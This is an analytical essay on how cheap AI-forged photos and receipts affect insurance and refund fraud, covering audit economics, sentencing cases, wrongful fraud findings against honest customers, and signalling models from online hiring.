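Australian insurers are building a joint fraud detection system with the technology companies Shift Technology and EXL. The Insurance Council of Australia announced the system in November 2025 and expected work to begin early in 2026, starting with car claims (*ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection*, 2025). The system will alert investigators to suspicious patterns across the market before insurers pay, and let them work together on organised fraud. The council's 49 members make up about 85% of the Australian industry. In October 2026, Australian insurers acknowledged that their defences had not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

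British insurers already have a shared body, the Insurance Fraud Bureau (IFB). CIR Magazine's *IFB to streamline counter-fraud data resources* describes the bureau's plan to use one platform in 2026 to manage investigations and combine data on ordinary claims, suspected fraud and confirmed fraud. Shift Technology's *IFB unveils counter-fraud platform to tackle insurance fraud* lists the databases involved, which include a register of fraud cases. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the bureau also promises to share more data with government, regulators and international agencies, according to Insurance Edge's *IFB Launches New Five Year Strategy on Counter Fraud* (2025). In *IFB's Jallow reveals new strategies to fight insurance fraud*, the bureau's director, Jallow, describes claims for pets that never existed and says the bureau has opened its pet fraud working groups to non-members.

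These systems should improve red flags, for example by showing that several insurers have received the same photo. A register also raises B, as long as other insurers charge the people on it more or refuse them cover.

They do less to commit insurers to investigating claims than Picard's agency would. As described, the Australian platform sends alerts that insurers use to start investigations, so an insurer can still ignore an alert because the investigation would cost too much. To prevent this, members would have to fund investigations jointly or publish how many alerts they follow up. Bourgeon and Picard think that reputation, delegation and common agencies reduce the commitment problem without removing it.

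Members may also hold back data. Insurance Times' *Briefing* describes the British industry as historically very reluctant to share it. An insurer that detects fraud better than its rivals has some reason to withhold data, because dishonest customers who avoid that insurer will go to its rivals.

### What a penalty is worth

A large penalty allows fewer audits only if liars who are caught suffer it. If a caught liar suffers the penalty with probability r, the required audit rate is t / (t + rB), where t is the payout and B is the penalty. For a payout of €1,284 and a penalty of €20,000, the rate is 6% if every caught liar suffers the penalty, 39% if one in ten does, and 87% if one in 100 does.

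The true chance of being punished for fraud seems to be low. Virginia's police unit for insurance fraud received 3,159 referrals in 2025 and declined three-quarters of them, according to Virginia State Police's *2025 Annual Report*. There were 27 convictions and $62,910 in ordered restitution that year, while the unit spent $8.04 million, partly on training and on advertising meant to deter fraud. In New York, the state office that investigates workers' compensation fraud received 1,520 complaints and reported 22 arrests, according to *State report finds $1.9M in workers’ comp fraud, arrests surge in 2025* (2026). But it uncovered $1.9 million of fraud that year and recovered more than $1.7 million, although some of the recovered money may have come from older cases. Many referrals and complaints are presumably mistaken, so the share of real fraudsters who are taken to court is higher than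 these figures suggest.

Aviva reports that the most serious fraud it uncovered led to more than 37 years of prison and suspended sentences in 2025. By September the total had passed 32 years, nine more than in all of 2024 (Aviva, 2025). Aviva found 18,400 suspect claims, so the 37 years average about 18 hours per claim. If people would pay £50,000 to avoid a one-year sentence, the threat of a sentence is equivalent to an expected penalty of about £100 per suspect claim, compared with an average claim of £12,700.

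But deterrence depends on what people believe, and most consumers in Verisk's survey expected people who were caught to face legal action. Publicity about a few severe sentences may therefore deter more people than the averages imply. That deterrence could also fail quickly if people who get caught tell their friends that nothing happened.

Prosecutors also need proof, which a flag from an image detector doesn't provide. In one British case, a man claimed for burglaries in which thieves had supposedly taken valuable Lego sets. AXA noticed that he had used the same receipts in different claims, according to the City of London Police. Manufacturers and retailers confirmed to officers that the documents were false. Officers also found matching Lego on display in his living room. Someone with an image generator wouldn't need to reuse a receipt, so insurers may lose that warning sign, but the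 shop's records would still expose the forgery.

Guilty claimants can now also blame deepfakes. Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer* covers a man who supported a claim with altered bank statements and a forged Los Angeles police report, and eventually pleaded guilty. Other recent frauds needed no fake images. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a Kansas driver bought collision cover after a crash and lied about the date. The IRS's *Two Chinese nationals sentenced to federal prison* (2026) describes a ring that returned thousands of counterfeit iPhones and other devices to Apple. The Chinese news site CQNews reports the sentence imposed in the Hengshan fruit case.

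| Case and date of sentence | Obtained or lost | Sentence | Money ordered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four burglary claims, December 2025 | Over £14,000 | 28 months in prison | Repayment of the proceeds | City of London Police |
| 25 travel and home claims, February 2025 | £61,380 | Two years, suspended | Not given | City of London Police |
| Car claim with forged documents, April 2025 | £59,987 | Two years, suspended, and 300 hours of unpaid work | £59,987 and £6,000 in costs | Insurance Business |
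| False accident date, April 2026 | Not given | Two years' probation | $1,000 fine | Insurance Journal |
| Over 100 fruit refunds, reported July 2026 | About 16,000 yuan | One year in prison | 5,000 yuan fine | CQNews |
| Apple returns, August 2026 | At least $16.2 million | 78 months in prison for the leader | $16.2 million | IRS |

The sentences don't rise steadily with the amount obtained. The Lego claimant obtained the least of the three British defendants but was the only one to go to prison, perhaps because he had invented identities. The criminal record of the man in Hengshan may also have affected his sentence. British law allows up to ten years for such fraud, according to Electrical Times' *Using AI To Fake Van Insurance Claims Could Land You 10 Years*, but all three British defendants received less than a quarter of that. The Lego sentence also came almost four years after his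 last false claim. To someone who discounts future penalties by 20% a year, a £20,000 penalty four years away is equivalent to one of about £8,200 today.

Four of these six cases involve a series of claims or refunds. A single fake lunch receipt or an extra £607 on a home claim is unlikely to reach a court, so the payer has to penalize most small lies itself, which it can do by rejecting the whole claim, dismissing the employee or closing the account.

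A harsher penalty does not reduce the average harm from wrong accusations. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 honest claims a year, and its audits wrongly find fraud in 1% of the honest claims they examine. With a penalty of €5,000, it audits 204 of the claims and wrongly punishes about two people a year, who each lose €6,284. With a penalty of €20,000, it audits 60 and wrongly punishes about one person every two years, who loses €21,284. The average loss per honest claimant is €12.84 in both cases. It always equals the error rate multiplied by the payout, because p(t + B) = t at the lowest audit rate that deters lying, where p is the audit rate, t the payout and B the penalty. A larger penalty concentrates the same average loss on fewer people, and only more accurate audits reduce it.

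### Paying for fraud through prices

The rival forecast is that payers will change very little and pass the cost of small fraud on to honest customers. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* acknowledges that insurers already set their prices to cover some fraud.

For small claims, this is often the cheapest choice. If a share s of claims is false, a measure that stops a share r of them is worth at most r × s × t per claim, where t is the amount claimed. When 2% of claims are false and the measure stops half of those, a shop should spend no more than 40 cents on each $40 refund request, while an insurer could spend up to $50 on each $5,000 claim. If 5% of orders lead to a refund request and 2% of the requests are false, the shop can cover the loss by raising its prices about 0.1%, which most customers would never notice.

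This forecast is weak because it assumes the share of false claims is fixed. If paying without question leads more people to lie and the share reaches 10%, the same measure is worth $2 per request. Sellers with thin margins, such as the fruit merchant who earns one yuan per order, will reach that point sooner than the average shop.

### Forecasts by market and claim size

These forecasts run to the end of 2028.

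| Market and claim size | Forecast | Reason | Sign to watch | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $20 | Shops keep paying, raise prices slightly and block repeat claimants | A check costs more than the refund | Limits on refunds per account | Shops routinely demand returns or live video | Absorption predicted, blocking observed in China |
| Refunds of $20 to $200 | Automatic approval declines | Fakes are now profitable at this size, and some checks are affordable | Lower limits, more required returns | Limits stay the same or rise while false refunds increase | Partly observed in China |
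| Expense claims under $100 | Employers check a few claims at random | Losing a job is a large penalty | Random checks below the approval limit | Employers raise their limits without adding checks | Predicted |
| Car damage under $5,000 | Insurers pay for more repairs and give less cash | The mechanic sees the car | A larger share for network repair shops | Photo-based cash payments grow faster than repairs | Predicted |
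| Home contents under $5,000 | Higher deductibles, more replacements | Nobody can inspect stolen goods | New terms for theft and accidental damage | Terms stay the same while false claims rise | Predicted |
| Insurance claims over $10,000 | More joint investigations and prosecutions | An audit is cheap compared with the payout | Cases that shared platforms uncover | Platforms open but investigations don't increase | Platforms announced, effect predicted |
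| Personal loans | Smaller first loans for people with only paper proof of income | A small loan limits what a forger gains | A widening gap in loan size between applicants with paper proof and those with direct data | Lenders offer both groups the same amount | Predicted |

The forecast for home contents is the least certain because an insurer that raises its deductible may lose honest customers to a rival that doesn't. The forecast for large claims is more certain because audits of claims that size already saved more money than they cost before forgery became cheap.

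Existing statistics won't settle much of this. Every insurer in Verisk's survey had already acted in some way against digital media fraud, but that figure doesn't show how many changed what they pay for. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* is part of a yearly series that counts only detected fraud. A retailer could run a better test by lowering the automatic limit from $50 to $20 for a random half of its customers. If requests between $20 and $50 fall sharply in that half, and the retailer finds few honest customers among those who stopped asking, the lower limit is worth keeping. If customers just request amounts slightly under $20 instead, the retailer needs a yearly cap.

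## Effects on honest customers and on trust

When a shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $20, an honest buyer with a broken $35 vase has to post the pieces back or show them on a video call, whereas before a photo was enough.

"Trust" here can refer to whether payers believe claimants, whether claimants expect fair treatment, or whether strangers are willing to deal with each other at all. Claimants' expectations affect whether people with real losses bother to claim. The three kinds of trust can change separately. For example, a shop can doubt every photo it receives and still sell to anyone who orders.

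### What the public figures measure

In Britain, the closest measure of whether insurers believe claimants is the share of claims they accept. Which?'s *FCA figures reveal home insurance still falling short on payouts* reports that insurers paid 70.7% of claims on combined buildings and contents policies in 2024, down from 71.9% in 2023. The share fell from 76.5% to 73.5% on contents-only policies and barely changed, at 63.2%, on buildings-only policies. It was above 90% for most other kinds of insurance.

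Easily forged evidence would probably affect contents insurance most, because insurers can't inspect stolen goods, but a three-point fall in the acceptance rate in one year is weak evidence of this. Insurers also reject truthful claims that the policy doesn't cover, and the FCA attributes part of the low acceptance rates in home and travel insurance to customers' poor understanding of their policies. A better measure of the effect on honest customers would be the share of genuine claimants whom insurers ask for extra proof.

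Complaints give some idea of whether customers feel fairly treated. According to Financial Reporter's *Financial services complaints creep up by 0.9%*, complaints about insurance rose by 10.1% between the first and second halves of 2025, to 790,329, while complaints about banking, pensions, investments and home finance fell. *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims* (Visavadia, 2026) reports Which? research showing that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, sided with the customer in more than half of home insurance cases. The ombudsman sees only the disputes that customers pursue, so this share doesn't measure how often insurers make wrong decisions overall. The FCA found that most people who made a home or travel claim in 2024 were satisfied with the result. None of these figures shows how many disputes concerned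 suspected fakes.

Strangers' willingness to trade is easiest to measure in online hiring, where researchers have compared how many jobs were filled before and after AI-written applications became common.

### Genuine evidence that insurers disbelieve

In September 2026 Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the loss adjusters Woodgate & Clark, was concerned that genuine claim footage was being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). This is one investigator's warning, not a measure of how often it happens, but it is notable because investigators more often worry about the fakes they miss. Ferrara predicts the same problem and argues that it rewards anyone who gains from denial or delay. Insurers can gain from both. If staff can't recognise fakes, telling them to be more suspicious makes the problem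 worse, because nearly all the extra claims they refuse will be honest.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, from early 2026, shows how a wrongful refusal can happen. A leak had damaged a woman's flat. Protector Insurance paid for the floor but refused the rest of the claim as fraudulent because she had copied her builder's quotes into a Word document. She sent the insurer her messages with the builder and the builder's contact details. Checking the quotes would have cost about as much as a phone call, but Protector offered no evidence that it had tried to contact the builder. The ombudsman told it to reconsider the claim, pay her £500 and remove any fraud markers against her name.

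The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271*, from 2022, shows how long the harm can last. U K Insurance had refused a claim for a stolen laptop because the metadata of two photos dated them after the theft. The couple learned of the resulting fraud marker when a lender turned them down for a mortgage. The ombudsman noted that a wrong phone setting or a download from the cloud can change a photo's date, so the metadata was a reason to investigate further but did not prove fraud. The couple received £300. The ombudsman's reasoning would also apply to a flag from an image detector.

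Customers who dispute fraud allegations don't always win. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5672565*, a man didn't respond when his insurer asked about inconsistencies in his accommodation invoices, and the ombudsman let the fraud finding stand. In Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding*, Australia's complaints authority, AFCA, allowed QBE to pause a car claim until the customer supplied more information, but found the fraud allegation unproven. Insurance News' *'No compelling evidence'* covers a man who won his case after his insurer suspected him of arranging the theft of his car, which police had found burnt out. The insurer noted that he was behind on his loan repayments. Debt may be a useful warning sign, but many people in debt have their cars stolen.

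People can also use forged evidence to charge customers money they don't owe. Hall describes an Airbnb guest who faced a bill of more than £12,000 for damage to a New York apartment. The guest argued that the host had altered the photos. Airbnb eventually agreed, apologised and refunded nearly £4,300.

### Delay and extra work

Even an honest customer who eventually gets paid can lose a lot of time. Which?'s *Home insurance customers affected by extreme weather still left exposed by insurers* describes a woman whose roof came off in a storm. She thought her insurer's offers, including £24,000 and £26,000, were too low, so she got quotes from the traders who had built her extension to prove it. The insurer paid in full in November 2025, nearly two years after the storm. Nobody had suspected an AI fake in her case, but if insurers come to doubt quotes and photos, more customers will have to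 gather proof like this.

Customers also pay for fraud and audits through their premiums. In the reworked figures for the European insurer that Dionne and colleagues studied, weaker red flags and more dishonest claimants together raised this cost from €59 to €116 per claim filed.

### Honest people who do not claim

A fraud marker can cost far more than a small claim is worth, so the risk of getting one by mistake can keep an honest person from claiming. If q is the chance of a wrongful fraud finding, B the penalty and h the value of the time a claim takes, claiming is worthwhile only when

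t > (qB + h) / (1 − q).

An honest customer who would lose a mortgage offer if wrongly judged fraudulent might face a penalty of £20,000, and making a claim might take £30 worth of time. If the chance of that wrong judgement (q) is 0.1%, it makes sense to claim for any loss above about £50. The minimum rises to about £232 at 1% and £1,084 at 5%. People who dislike risk would set it higher.

People act on what they believe q to be. Publicity about investigations deters liars, but it also frightens honest customers who doubt that the investigators are accurate. Those who don't claim as a result get nothing for their premiums, and they don't appear in acceptance rates or complaint figures.

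A 1998 thesis, *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?*, reaches the same conclusion for customers who dislike risk. It also finds that wrongful punishment makes the insurer's threat to audit credible. Refusing honest claims makes audits more profitable, as do the small-print cuts that Bourgeon and Picard describe. An ombudsman removes much of the incentive to refuse honest claims by making the insurer pay both the claim and compensation, but only for customers who complain.

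### Why honest customers leave first

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can shrink when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers of used cars offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls with it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* applies this argument to work that is costly to inspect. Once evaluators stop checking, they reward everyone as if their work were average, and the careful producers with the highest costs leave first.

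In insurance, the premium rises instead. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 honest customers each claim an average of €100 a year, and the most they would pay for cover is spread evenly between €100 and €150. Each dishonest customer costs the insurer €500 a year, and the premium just covers all claims.

| Dishonest customers per 1,000 honest ones | Premium once the market settles | Honest customers who leave |
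|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | None |
| 10 | €104 | 9% |
| 20 | €110 | 19% |
| 30 | €118 | 36% |
| 34 | No premium covers the claims | All |

The dishonest customers stay because even €118 is a good deal for them. Each honest customer who leaves raises the average claim, which drives out more of them. The market can sustain 33 dishonest customers but not 34, so an insurer may get little warning before the market fails.

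Several things can stop the process before the market collapses. If honest customers would pay up to €200 for cover, the market could survive 71 dishonest customers. The law usually requires drivers to have some insurance, so they can't all leave. In the example, the insurer never audits anyone, but a real insurer would start investigating long before its last honest customer left.

### What happened to cover letters

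The best measurements of what happens when evidence becomes easy to produce come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. A language model scored each application from 0 to 18 on how well it was tailored to the job. Signs that the worker had read the job post counted most, and recycled letters received no points for tailoring.

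Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but those who took longer wrote better-tailored letters, and workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to complete the job successfully. A letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
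| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that matches a better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Share of jobs filled, before = 100 | 100 | 97 |

The later tailoring scores and price cuts come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. Letters improved, but employers valued a good letter less than before. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less time.

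The fall in jobs filled could have other causes. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which changes only whether letters are informative, losing that information led employers to fill 1.5% fewer jobs and wages to fall by 5%. The total benefit to workers fell by 4%, while the benefit to employers rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Hiring continued even though more than 99.9% of applications in the data came from workers who had never worked for the employer they applied to.

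Cui and colleagues studied the same platform using a simpler measure of tailoring, based on shared keywords. Within a month of the AI tool's launch, the link between tailoring and employer replies weakened, even for letters written without the tool. Workers who still wrote careful letters by hand therefore got less credit for them, much as an honest driver now gets less credit for ten genuine photos.

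Forged receipts harm honest people differently from AI-written cover letters. A forged receipt supports a lie, unlike a cover letter that a good worker writes with AI. An employer usually hires one person, so a weak applicant with a polished letter can take a strong one's place. An insurer can pay every genuine claim, but forgers still harm honest customers through higher premiums, delays and mistakes. An employer may also ignore cover letters altogether, while an insurer still owes money on genuine claims.

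### When hard evidence restores the difference

Two 2026 models concern whether able workers can still stand out once AI makes imitation easy. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), applicants can submit written work, which AI can help produce, and *hard evidence* that AI cannot help produce, such as a supervised work trial.

Suppose an employer's good opinion is worth $1,000 to any applicant. To stand out by letter alone, an able applicant has to write one that a weak applicant would need $1,000 of effort to match. If the able applicant can write it for 80% of that, the letter takes $800 of effort. If AI narrows the gap and the figure rises to 95%, it takes $950. Suppose the employer then adds a work trial that costs able applicants only 30% of what it costs weak ones. A trial that would cost a weak applicant $1,000 separates the two without any letter, and the able applicant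 spends $300, less than the $800 the letter took before AI.

A shorter trial is less reliable. If it costs a weak applicant only $600, the able applicant may still need a letter, and will spend $560 in total. At some prices for AI assistance, the employer can't tell able applicants from at least some weak ones because they send the same signals. Vaccari also finds that more verification can reduce what employers learn, because a company that sells AI assistance may respond by designing its product for weaker applicants. This result seems unlikely to apply to insurance, since people use image generators for many things besides claims.

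*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The market can still identify each worker's ability correctly, but the most able workers may have to work harder than before to stay ahead of those who buy AI output. If the submitted work has no value except as a signal of ability, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from AI in that outcome and some lose. A photo of a dent in an insurance claim is similar, since it is useful only as evidence. In the model, watermarks can help or harm workers, depending on the market.

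In insurance claims, a garage's own record can serve the same purpose as the work trial. A driver with a real dent can easily get one, while a forger needs a dishonest garage. As with any other way of forging evidence, the insurer can stop auditing such claims only if using a dishonest garage costs the forger more than the payout.

### Who cannot supply the proof

Hard evidence helps only people who can get it. When cover letters lost their value, employers turned to reputation scores, which favour established workers and are a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so many good newcomers looked no better than bad ones.

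A shop that judges buyers by their account history creates a similar problem. If 9 of 900 requests from established buyers are false, and 5 of 100 from new buyers are false, reviewing only the new buyers catches 5 of the 14 false requests. Among honest buyers, only the 95 newcomers are delayed. If the shop refuses them, they may never build the history they need.

Requiring photos signed by the camera excludes people with older phones, and requiring direct salary data excludes people paid in cash. Hiring data show a disadvantage for newcomers, but the effects of older phones and informal income are inferred from how the checks work. The number of people who fail every check depends on how much these groups overlap. Suppose a tenth of customers lack a new phone, a tenth lack an account history and a tenth lack formal income. If the three are unrelated, one customer in 1,000 lacks all of them,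 but if the same people lack each one, it is one in ten. Someone who has recently moved to a new country and works for cash could easily lack all three.

### Legal limits on refusals and scores

The law generally makes it harder to accuse a customer of fraud than to ask for more evidence. Insurance News reports that, according to AFCA, a false statement in Australia counts as fraud only if the customer made it knowingly or recklessly. A customer who overlooked a chatbot's mistake might be careless but not reckless. In the British laptop case, the ombudsman expected the insurer to show that fraud was more likely than not. If 2% of receipts were fake, most flags from any of the receipt checks tested earlier would be wrong, so a flag alone could not meet that standard.

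The Consumer Duty also requires British insurers to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. The FCA says home and travel insurers need to do more to meet it. The duty sets no maximum false alarm rate, so an insurer must judge how many honest customers it can reasonably investigate. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by greatly slowing down or wrongly denying legitimate claims.

EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a contract makes such a decision necessary, the customer can demand human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. These rules protect a rejected borrower better than a shopper who loses a $20 refund, because that loss probably isn't serious enough to qualify. Human review also achieves little if the reviewer only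 looks at the same photo. In the case of the retyped quotes, the useful step would have been to call the builder.

### Could better checks help honest customers?

Some honest customers may end up better off than before. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* describes Riskified software that offers trusted shoppers faster refunds and sends risky requests for review. Competition also discourages shops from checking too much. Mondaq's *The rise of AI-generated damage claims* points out that customers are more likely to shop elsewhere if returns become too burdensome.

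On average, honest customers gain from a check if the saving per claim exceeds the value of their time plus the cost of wrongful refusals. Undoing the damage in the European insurer's example would save about €57 per claim. If the check takes half an hour of a customer's time, worth €10, and leads the insurer to wrongly refuse 1% of honest claims of €1,284, it costs honest customers about €23 per claim. They gain as long as the insurer passes the saving on through lower premiums and wrongly refuses fewer than about 3.7% of honest claims.

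The average also depends on what happens to people who can't supply the proof. Of 1,000 honest claimants, 50 might have no garage record. Refusing those 50 would cost them €64,200, more than the €57,000 that the check saves on all 1,000 claims. Auditing them would cost €14,000 and preserve most of the saving. But the insurer keeps the €64,200 if it refuses them, so it has no reason to audit them unless complaints, regulators or lost customers make refusal more expensive.
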